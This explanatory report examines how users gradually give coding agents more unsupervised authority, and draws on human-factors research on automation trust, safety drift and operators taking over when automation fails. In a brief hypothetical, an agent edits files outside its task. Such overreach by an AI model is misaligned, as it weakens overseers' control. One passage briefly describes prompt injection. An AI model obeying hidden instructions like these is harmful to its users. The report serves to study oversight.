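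That 25% cannot be compared directly with the 20% and 40% in the February study. It is based on how sessions started, so it leaves out people who switched off permission prompts partway through. It also doesn't measure what the agents could access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a built-in sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions, as a safer way to avoid prompts. Someone who bypasses prompts inside a well-configured sandbox gives the agent much less authority than someone who does so on a computer with access to live systems.

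Anthropic published the June figures, along with an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed commands, as part of its case for auto mode. It therefore had a reason to emphasize how loosely people use manual permissions, but the figures are specific enough to be informative.

From August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Figures from before and after these changes aren't directly comparable, because a rise in sessions without prompts after August may reflect a company's decision about defaults, and many of those sessions have a second model checking the agent's actions. Old rules also remain in the settings files, and any that auto mode suspends apply again when the user switches to another mode.

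### Evidence from other products

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to measure how much work people hand over to agents. It reports that weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

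These figures measure how much work people delegate to agents, but reveal little about how much agents may do without approval, because a user can assign a day's work and still approve every command. The tenfold rise also partly depends on how often people use Codex, since someone who makes more requests is more likely to make at least one big one. Working with several agents seems routine for some developers. The 14 experienced developers whom Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *ParallelPilot* estimated they spent about 45% of their coding time running agents in parallel, typically three at once.

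*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on Anthropic's figures, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour, and users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. The collection covers eight widely used coding agents, but about 69% of it comes from Claude Code, so it is a better test of whether Anthropic's figures are plausible than of whether they apply to other products.

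Anthropic found that agents stop to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt them, while Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely ask. Both findings could be true if people interrupt even more rarely.

They also found that the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the accepted code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers could still have read every line in these sessions. Users kept more of the agent's code in them than in sessions where they shared the writing. The researchers note that this could mean either that the code was better or that people checked it less.

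Agents inside businesses looked far more restricted, at least in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most 10 and 47% said fewer than five. In interviews, developers said they limited the steps because reliability was their main problem.

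The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The contrast with Claude Code is still plausible, because in many of these systems the developers set the sequence of tasks in advance, so a user cannot extend the agent's authority by clicking "don't ask again".

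*How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,000 tools that connect to agents through a common standard. Tools that let agents change things, rather than just look things up or reason, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, as measured by downloads. Downloads are evidence of what people equip agents to do, but they don't show whether people then permitted agents to use the tools or whether agents called them.

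Even the same measure would be hard to compare across products. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode allows most actions inside a project by default, the opposite of Codex's approach. When an OpenCode user chooses "always allow" for a git commit, which saves a set of changes, the rule covers commits but not other git commands. The same choice can grant more in another product. Users who never change the settings therefore grant different amounts of authority in different products, and an auto-approve rate of 40% can reflect more authority in one product than in another.

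### How a flat average can hide growth

Anthropic says it would expect a stable median while many inexperienced users are joining. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A product starts with 100 users, who auto-approve 30% of their sessions. New users start at 20%, and everyone's rate rises by 10 percentage points each month. All users have the same number of sessions.

| When users joined | Number of users | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
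|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Month 2 | 100 | – | 20% | 30% |
| Month 3 | 200 | – | – | 20% |
| Average of all users | | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Median of all users | | 30% | 30% | 25% |

Every existing user grants more authority each month, but the average stays the same and the median falls in month 3. Unsupervised work also doubles each month, from 300 auto-approved sessions to 600 to 1,200, if each user runs 10 sessions a month.

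If nobody new joins in month 4, the average jumps to 40%, because the three groups are now at 60%, 40% and 30%. People would only be continuing as before, but the jump would look like a sudden change in behaviour. Anyone watching the average would have missed two months of growth and then attributed it to whatever happened in month 4.

This doesn't prove that Claude Code's users followed the same pattern. The stable median there is consistent with everyone granting more authority or with hardly anyone doing so. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to distinguish the two.

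### How to measure creep

The first requirement is to group users by when they started and follow each group, including the people who leave. Otherwise, newcomers hold down the average, and dropouts can make experienced users seem to have become more permissive than they did. A large sample alone is not enough for this. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, so the data can be used to describe the user base but not to follow most individuals over time.

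Granted autonomy also needs a dated record of every permission that someone adds or withdraws, with a note of whether the user, an administrator or the vendor made the change. For the invented team, it might look like this:

| Month | Change in permissions | Made by | Worst plausible result | What the agent used it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Test commands allowed | One developer | Damaged test data | Tests |
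| 3 | All Python commands allowed | One developer, during another task | Lost files, data sent outside | Mostly tests |
| 4 | Auto-approve switched on | The whole team | Anything the team's accounts can do | All of its work |
| 6 | None | – | No change | More work, with nobody watching |

The table has no withdrawals, and its last column shows that the Python rule permitted much more than the agent needed in month 3. *Aletheia* (2026) describes testing for this kind of excess by removing a permission and seeing whether the agent can still complete the task. The test is meant for permissions requested by the instruction files that come with software projects, but a team could apply it to its own rules. A permission that one task doesn't need may be essential for another, so the test would have to cover a fair sample of the team's work.

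Month 6 has no entry under permissions, so the team would also need to measure how much autonomy agents exercise, for example by counting the hours they work with nobody monitoring them.

Actions need to be weighted by how hard they are to undo. Suppose an agent takes 900 actions without approval in month 2, all of them reversible, and another 900 in month 3, of which 10 send data outside the company or delete files that have no backup. A simple count stays at 900. If an irreversible action counts as much as 10 reversible ones, the total rises by 10%, from 900 to 990. If it counts as much as 100, the total more than doubles, to 1,890. No agreed weight exists, so it is safer to report the irreversible actions separately, as a rise from 0 to 10.

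Most permission systems are not set up to track the gradual growth of an agent's authority, because they sort actions by technical command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) instead groups actions by everyday consequences, such as spending money, sending messages, deleting things and accessing private information. These categories were meant for people without a software background, but they would also suit tracking this growth, because a rule about deletion means roughly the same thing in any product.

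Reports should include extremes as well as medians, and should show which users the extremes come from. A developer who has 50 turns a day would reach a thousand in 20 working days, so a one-in-a-thousand turn could happen to an ordinary user about once a month. If the long turns in Anthropic's data are spread out this way, long unsupervised runs have become a normal part of the job. They could instead come from a few heavy users, which would call for attention to that small group.

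Only the companies that run the agents can collect most of this data, and outsiders currently cannot check their figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that AI companies publish measures of how well they oversee their own agents. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal systems and data to monitor such figures. The plan covers agents working inside Anthropic, not its customers' agents, but the same arrangement could be used to check what companies report about their users.

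## Why does authority shift to agents without anyone deciding that it should?

Usage data can show that people give agents more authority over time, but they do little to explain why. Older research suggests that authority may shift as people come to trust machines and as organizations use up their own safety margins, both of which can happen without anyone being careless.

### How success builds trust

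In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Trust differs from reliance, which is the behaviour of letting the machine do the work.

For the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurization plant, whose controls they could work by hand or leave to three automatic controllers. A fault affected their trust over several trials. A statistical model based on trust, confidence in their own manual skill and individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the automatic controllers.

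Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted automation, the less they monitored it. Lee and See describe how this trust can reinforce itself. When people rely on a machine, they can see it work, which builds their trust. They then monitor it less and may miss occasional failures, so their trust can keep growing. For example, a developer who never opens the agent's log will remember a session with a hidden error as a success.

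A visible failure can interrupt this loop, because the machine's worst behaviour affects trust especially strongly. The loop can also run in reverse, since people who stop using a machine no longer see whether it has improved. Small differences in initial trust can therefore lead one person to rely on automation almost completely and another to do everything by hand.

### What 200 clean actions prove

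Suppose an agent takes 200 actions without an error. If its true error rate is p, and one error doesn't make another more likely, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^200. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the error rate. A quick approximation of this bound is 3 divided by the number of error-free actions.

An agent that makes one error in 1,000 actions has an 82% chance of completing 200 actions without an error. If the team then lets it take 2,000 actions a month, it should expect about two errors a month at that rate, or 30 if the true rate is at the upper bound of 1.5%. The team would need about 3,000 actions without an error to lower that bound to 1 in 1,000.

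This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, 200 actions with no known error are compatible with an error rate of 3%. If they notice one in ten, the rate could be about 15%. A team that checks less may therefore find fewer errors while having weaker evidence that its agent is reliable. The calculation also assumes that future actions will resemble past ones, and 200 test runs are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it deletes files.

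### Pressure to save money and effort

Trust explains why people feel able to check less, but they also have reasons to want to check less. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes people at work as having some freedom in how they do their jobs, within three limits: the organization must not fail financially, the workload must be bearable and the work must stay safe. Workers look for easier methods, and managers push for cheaper ones. Both pressures move work away from the first two limits and towards the safety limit. Rasmussen compares everyday variation in how people work to the random motion of gas molecules, and argues that these pressures give the variation a direction.

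The safety limit is hard to see because breaching one of a system's several layers of defence usually has no visible effect while the others hold. How far one person can safely go also depends on what others have done to their own defences. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the operation had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, each trying to be cost-effective. He argues that if someone had prevented the final mistake in a case like this, another mistake would very likely have caused an accident later.

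The same thing could happen in a software team if one developer allows all Python commands because a colleague reviews the finished code, while the colleague only skims it because it has passed its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating test results as guarantees of correct code, although the researchers also cite studies in which agents' code passed its tests but didn't work.

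Rasmussen drew heavily on accidents, so his account doesn't show how often organizations under the same pressures stay safe. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described. This suggests his explanation is coherent, but a simulation built from his model can't show that real organizations behave that way.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on Rasmussen's work and distinguishes real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which often uses data from days or weeks. Permission prompts are a form of real-time oversight. If nobody on a team is responsible for systemic oversight, the team could answer every prompt sensibly and still not notice how much authority its agents had gained.

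### Getting used to warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard the normalization of deviance.

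In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. Engineers had analysed the O-ring erosion, and each successful mission seemed to confirm that the shuttle was safe to fly, so they gradually accepted more of it. *System Effects* adds that many parts of the shuttle showed anomalies on every mission, so the erosion didn't stand out as a sign of danger.

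*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay in which Johann Rehberger applies the idea of normalization of deviance to AI. Willison was concerned about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. He wondered whether anyone would care about this weakness without headline-grabbing examples of it causing real economic harm.

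The comparison with NASA works best when an agent has already misbehaved in small ways. For example, a developer might undo an agent's edits to files outside its task so often that the edits stop seeming like a problem. The comparison works less well when nobody has seen anything go wrong, since NASA's engineers had physical evidence of damage. It also requires an existing standard that people drifted away from, and a team may never have agreed on what its agent should be allowed to do.

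### Why permissions accumulate

Granting a permission saves effort immediately, while withdrawing it adds work and usually brings no visible benefit. Suppose a developer answers 40 prompts a day, each taking 10 seconds. An allow-rule that removes them saves about 2 hours and 13 minutes over 20 working days. Suppose the rule also creates a 1% chance each month of an accident that would take 500 hours to repair, and that answering the prompts would prevent it. The expected loss is 5 hours a month, which is more than the rule saves, so the developer should withdraw it. But in 99 months out of 100, the developer would see only the extra work.

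Stored rules also stay in force until someone removes them. Whoever removes one has to work out who still needs it, and may be blamed if a colleague's work stops. A developer has even less reason to remove a rule if an accident it allowed would mainly hurt customers or another team.

This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how strong the effect is for AI agents. Anthropic's June figures show how many Claude Code users had granted broad permissions, but not how many had withdrawn them.

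### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes several safeguards that Uber had removed, limited or hardly used.

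| Safeguard | What Uber did before the crash | Its reason | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking | Disabled both while its own system was driving | Possible radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Kept both on |
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Delayed it for one second, and ruled out hard braking that would only soften a crash | Concern about false alarms | Removed the delay and allowed braking to soften a crash |
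| Second operator | Removed this role about five months earlier | A new tablet simplified note-taking, and Uber could run more cars | Brought back the second operator |
| Video of the operator | Rarely reviewed it | None given | Installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor |

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own safety system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the system might have performed worse on the road.

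Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognized an emergency but delayed braking for a second without alerting the operator. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

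The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On her previous loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same section of road, and nothing had happened. But the fleet's trips with two operators were poor evidence about the safety of trips with one.

The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to check a system less when it has usually been right. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. Uber's managers checked the video infrequently but had still identified 18 operators who broke the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found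 no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

Uber chose to make these changes, so Tempe is only partly a case of authority shifting without a decision. But each change had its own rationale, and the company had no formal safety plan and no safety division or dedicated safety manager to consider the changes together. The board considered the loss of the second operator more serious because Uber had already weakened the technical safeguards.

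Uber's later repairs also illustrate why safeguards are easier to remove than to restore. Its engineers solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of Uber's own radars. They could perhaps have done this earlier, but it would have taken work and brought no visible benefit until the car needed to brake.

### Learning or drift?

Gradual delegation can also be rational. Agents improve, and people who use them every day learn which tasks the agents handle well. Lee and See discuss the possibility that people who monitor a reliable machine less are making the best trade-off between the effort of checking and the chance of a failure. They also treat the rejection of capable automation as a problem, so a team that never relaxed its rules could be making a mistake too.

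Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how long an error would take to repair. If a check takes one minute and would catch an error that takes 30 minutes to repair, it saves time only when the error rate is above 1 in 30, or 3.3%. After 200 clean actions, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.5%, so the team can reasonably stop checking. If the error would take 100 hours to repair, the threshold is 1 in 6,000, and the team would need about 18,000 clean actions to bring the upper bound below it. A record of 200 clean actions could therefore justify an allow-rule for harmless tests, but not one for every Python command.

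Lee and See's criteria for appropriate trust help distinguish learning from drift. Trust should match what the machine can do, differ between its functions and change when its abilities change. People can be selective in this way. In the experiments Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

A team could look for the following evidence:

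| What to examine | Learning | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Which permissions grow | Those for actions with a long, well-checked record | Those that save the most effort |
| After a change of model or project | People check more until they have new evidence | Old permissions carry over without review |
| After a busy period | People restore the checks they had dropped | The looser rules remain |
| Errors in a random sample of work | About as common as people expected | More common than people expected |

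The busy period is especially informative because the pressure to save effort changes while the agent's reliability may not. A sensible team might check less when time is short, but it would have no reason to keep the looser rules afterwards unless it had learned something in the meantime. The random sample needs to cover a fixed share of the work, however much the team trusts the agent. Otherwise, the team will find fewer errors simply because it is checking less.

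Existing usage data cannot settle the question. Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often than beginners, which is what both explanations predict.

The invented team would get a mixed result. The team allowed test commands after approving each one for a month, which looks like learning. But a developer added the Python rule in the middle of another task, and the agent then used it mostly for tests, so the team had little evidence about most of what the rule permitted.

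## Does more automation make people worse at taking over when it fails?

A team that gives its agents more authority in small steps usually assumes someone can take over when an agent fails. Laboratory experiments suggest that people get worse at this as automation does more of a task, especially once it chooses what to do. Researchers know much less about professionals in realistic conditions, and the few studies of them have led to a long dispute.

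### Losing track and losing skill

Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, what that means, and what it will do next. For example, a developer might see that an agent is editing a settings file, realize that the company's live website uses that file, and expect the site to go down when the agent restarts the server. A developer who notices only the edit has some awareness, but not enough to prevent the outage.

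*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive link between situation awareness and how well people performed a task. The link does not show that awareness causes good performance, since people who are good at a task probably also find it easier to follow what is happening.

People who have been supervising automation may struggle to do the task themselves when the automation fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and attribute it to a possible loss of both situation awareness and skill. Skill is harder to recover during an outage, because a developer can read an agent's logs to catch up on what it did but can't relearn how to repair a database in that time.

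### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, examines what happens to the operators of automated industrial processes. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to replace them, but designers' own mistakes can become a major source of trouble. A designer who automates as much as possible also leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", which are the ones the designer couldn't work out how to automate.

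Operators still have to monitor the automation and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilize the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. In passages quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), Bainbridge argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the judgment of how large a correction to make and when. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one. They may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth, much as someone unused to a slow-responding shower turns it from too hot to too cold.

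Operators also usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than they do during normal operation.

The part of this argument about manual skill doesn't apply well to coding agents, because developers don't steer software by hand from second to second, but the part about diagnosis applies better. When an agent's changes bring down a website, someone who made none of the edits has to find the one that caused the failure. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, they can ask another agent for help, but this may not help much if both agents run on the same model and misdiagnose the fault in the same way.

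### When an expert system failed

Endsley and Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a decision. They varied how much control participants had and measured how long participants took to make decisions after the expert system failed.

Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants' level of control strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely came from shifting from actively working through information to passively receiving it. A later meta-analysis found no consistent effect of automation on workload in this experiment, so overwork is an unlikely explanation.

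The participants were students with no other task to do, so the experiment is a limited guide to professional work. It also can't show much about skill loss, because the students were new to the task and had little skill to lose.

Another experiment involving Endsley produced different results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, tested a range of automation levels in a task that kept changing as people worked on it. According to the later meta-analysis, awareness tended to rise with automation in this experiment, while performance after a failure hardly changed.

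### Eighteen experiments combined

Christopher Wickens and his colleagues use the term "lumberjack effect" for the idea that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, recounts that a 2014 meta-analysis tested the idea on 18 experiments. Three of these four researchers had worked on the meta-analysis.

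Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these from least to most automated, using the rules for stages and levels described earlier, and gave fully manual conditions a rank of 0. One researcher assigned the ranks and two others checked them. The researchers then ranked the conditions by their results, treating two results as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

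They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, which makes three pairs of conditions. If people take over less well with more automation in all three pairs, tau is −1. If they do worse in two pairs and better in one, tau is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.33. A value of 0 means no consistent direction, and +1 means people always do better with more automation. An adjusted version of tau handles tied results.

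The researchers calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Experiments in the predicted direction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 | 12 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 5 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 | 6 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 5 | 0.049 |

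The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero in the predicted direction if automation had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the benefit for routine performance is clear, the decline after returning to manual control is significant, and the other two results are borderline. These tests covered only effects in the predicted direction. Testing for effects in either direction would roughly double the p-values, leaving only routine performance below the threshold.

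The meta-analysis's tau of −0.337 is evidence that takeovers tend to get worse with more automation, but it doesn't show how much worse, so it doesn't mean that performance fell by a third. An experiment with two conditions scores −1 if takeovers are significantly worse with more automation, whether people need two extra seconds or two extra minutes. It scores 0 if the difference isn't significant, even if that is only because the experiment had too few participants.

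Automation can still be worthwhile when it makes people worse at taking over. Suppose that moving from month 4's arrangement to month 6's saves the invented team 40 hours of watching each month, but lengthens its one monthly recovery from a failure from 2 hours to 6. If only the team's time matters, the change saves 36 hours a month. If each extra hour of downtime also harms customers as much as losing 20 hours of work, the four extra hours bring a total loss of 84 hours, more than twice the 40 hours of watching saved.

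These experiments tested what happened when automation stopped working entirely, which is similar to an agent crashing, losing its connection or getting stuck. The situation is different when an agent does the wrong thing without giving any sign of it, because a person has to notice the error before taking over.

### From analysing to choosing

The pattern was strongest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after returning to manual control.

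The researchers' explanation is that choosing an action makes people work through the situation, which helps them if they later have to take over. They recommend keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever takeovers are a serious concern. They also doubt the simple rule that medium automation is best, because they found no level below which more automation had no drawbacks.

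However, the figure of −0.90 is much less certain than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control, with values of −0.816 and −1. The same three researchers conducted both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The meta-analysts looked for the boundary after seeing the main results, so it is more a promising hypothesis than a tested prediction.

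If the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action is real, an agent may cross it before it acts on its own. The researchers count recommending a medical treatment as support for action selection, even if a doctor makes the final decision. By the same logic, an agent is analysing information when it reports that a database is running out of connections, but it is helping to select an action once it recommends raising the limit.

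The invented team's agent was on the action side from month 1 because it proposed every command. The earlier profile gave it a low score for selecting actions because nothing happened without approval, but the developer was already choosing whether to accept a command instead of deciding what command to run. Removing the prompts in month 4 further reduced the developer's part in the choice. The meta-analysis doesn't separate the effect of moving from recommending to acting, so it can't show which change would do more harm to the developer's ability to take over.

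Keeping an analysis aid alongside a more automated one can help, but only if the analysis remains reliable. In a simulated air traffic control task, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) found that people were worse at detecting a failure of the more automated aid when the analysis aid also failed. They seemed to have relied too much on the analysis aid, which highlighted aircraft, to decide where to look. This is a particular concern with AI agents, because the same model often interprets the evidence and chooses the action. A developer who relies on the agent's explanation to check its choice may miss an error that affects both.

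### Do professionals show the same pattern?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object to applying these results to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. Their results were mixed:

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after returning to manual control | Situation awareness |
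|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their specialty | −0.816 | Not measured | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel in a futuristic scenario | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured | Not measured |

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may support predictions about simple work, but see little evidence for the pattern in complex settings. The table supports this criticism, but is only weak evidence that the pattern is absent. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured a return to manual control. The first experiment had six participants and the second had three for each level of automation, so both could easily have missed an effect.

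The two researchers also had results from their own experiment, published in full as Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. They tested the plant's pressure relief system using software that helped them follow the procedures, with one manual condition and three degrees of automation. During the test, a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the plant from losing coolant and cooling too quickly.

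Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning didn't find the predicted effects on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

### An unresolved dispute

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. One was that a valve failed, not the procedure software, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the automation itself fails. This is only partly convincing, because the software could not continue while the valve was stuck, and real automation often stops for reasons like this. But software that helps people manage faults could make them better at dealing with a faulty valve and still leave them unable to cope when the software is wrong.

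Their objection to the measure of situation awareness is stronger. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgments. An operator could know that a valve was important without having known at the time whether it was open. Jamieson and Skraaning later defended the measure by pointing out that the stuck valve kept causing problems throughout the scenario, so the operators had to keep track of it. They also wanted to avoid interrupting realistic work with questions. These are good reasons for the choice, but a rating of importance is still an indirect measure of what an operator knew at a given moment.

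The operators' own ratings also showed more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought the original paper should have given these ratings more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with new software or a dislike of automation. Both are possible, since operators can notice a growing weakness before it affects their performance, but can also distrust a tool that isn't making them perform worse.

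The other two objections were that eight crews might be too few to reveal an effect, and that the experiment didn't measure routine performance. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed their results with data from two more scenarios. They again found no significant effect on response time or task performance, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.70. The result makes a large effect in these scenarios less likely, but more data of the same kind can't resolve the objection about what failed.

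In a 2021 talk at NASA, Wickens repeated the main prediction and added that automation causes fewer problems when people can see what it is doing. Further exchanges in 2024 did not settle the disagreement. Supporters of the lumberjack effect pointed to a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents linked to automation, 58% of which involved people being out of the loop or lacking situation awareness. The list shows that professionals can have this problem, but it doesn't show that they have it more often with more automation, because it leaves out flights on which pilots took over successfully.

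Other differences between experiments may explain some of the conflicting results. Automation can free up attention, which may improve people's awareness if they use it to follow the task, but not if they turn to something else. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the number of tasks mattered, though it had few experiments to compare. The invented team's developers run five agents at once in month 6, so they have plenty else to attend to.

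Experiments also tend to include several failures in one session. People often respond poorly to the first failure and better to later ones because they have learned to expect them. The overseer of an agent that works for months before a serious failure has no such warning, so these experiments could underestimate how poorly people respond when very reliable agents fail.

Wickens and colleagues call it an open question whether the effect applies to complex workplaces. There is reasonably good evidence that students in laboratory tasks take over less well from more automated systems, but too little to know whether trained professionals do. Software developers who oversee agents know their field, but few practise emergencies the way licensed nuclear operators do, so neither the students nor the trained professionals are a close match for them.

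### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Most of these experiments were too short to show the slow loss of skill that concerned Bainbridge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that this loss of skill is now affecting people who use AI agents.

They argue that good oversight requires attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the task. People who leave the task to an agent get less practice at gathering evidence, comparing explanations and solving problems. As these abilities weaken, people become less able to judge the agent's work and may rely on it more. Beginners may never develop the expertise they need to oversee an agent in the first place.

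Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. AI companies often train and evaluate models using people's responses. If tired overseers approve plans because the plans sound confident, a company may count these approvals as successes and train its next model to produce more such plans, which would make careful review even less likely. The researchers cite evidence for parts of this loop, such as users preferring chatbots that agree with them, but they present the full loop as a possibility.

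The sources they cite about the effects on people provide several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it is based on | Why it falls short of showing that overseers lose skill |
|---|---|---|
| A 2025 study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies | Doctors' work after exposure to AI | Observational, and about a detection aid rather than an agent |
| A 2025 study of people writing essays with a language model | Brain connectivity, measured with EEG | Brain activity is not a direct measure of skill |
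| Accounts by a doctor, a programmer and an anonymous Reddit user | Personal experience | People can misjudge their own abilities, and those who write about a problem are not typical |
| Interviews with developers who use agents | Developers' descriptions of their work | Feeling distant from the code may reflect lost awareness rather than lost skill |
| Research on industrial plants and automated navigation | Theory and experiments about other machines | The comparison with AI agents is an analogy |

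The colonoscopy study comes closest to measuring skill loss, because it concerns how professionals perform a real task. It covered several medical centres, so a problem at a single clinic is less likely to explain the results. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could also have affected the results. Finding growths in a live image also relies on a trained eye, while judging an agent's plan relies more on reasoning, and these abilities might fade at different rates.

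The essay study found lower brain connectivity in people who used a language model, as one might expect when someone hands over part of the writing. To show a loss of skill, a study would have to test how well these people write afterwards without help, and compare them with similar people who had not used the model.

None of these sources tests how well people work without agents after overseeing them for months. Unused skills plausibly fade, and the medical evidence gives some reason to expect this with AI, but it is still a hypothesis that overseeing agents has this effect.

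The slogan is also wrong about the cause of skill loss, which is mainly delegation rather than oversight. A developer who reviews agents' work in the morning and writes code by hand in the afternoon still gets practice, despite doing a lot of overseeing. One who neither writes nor reviews code does hardly any overseeing but would probably lose skill faster. If lack of practice causes the loss, the amount of unassisted work a person still does should predict it better than the time they spend overseeing.

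Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only provides results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize and follow as they happen. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee than search engines, but it doesn't rule out people getting better at overseeing them. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This is plausible because experience with one model may not prepare people well for the next.

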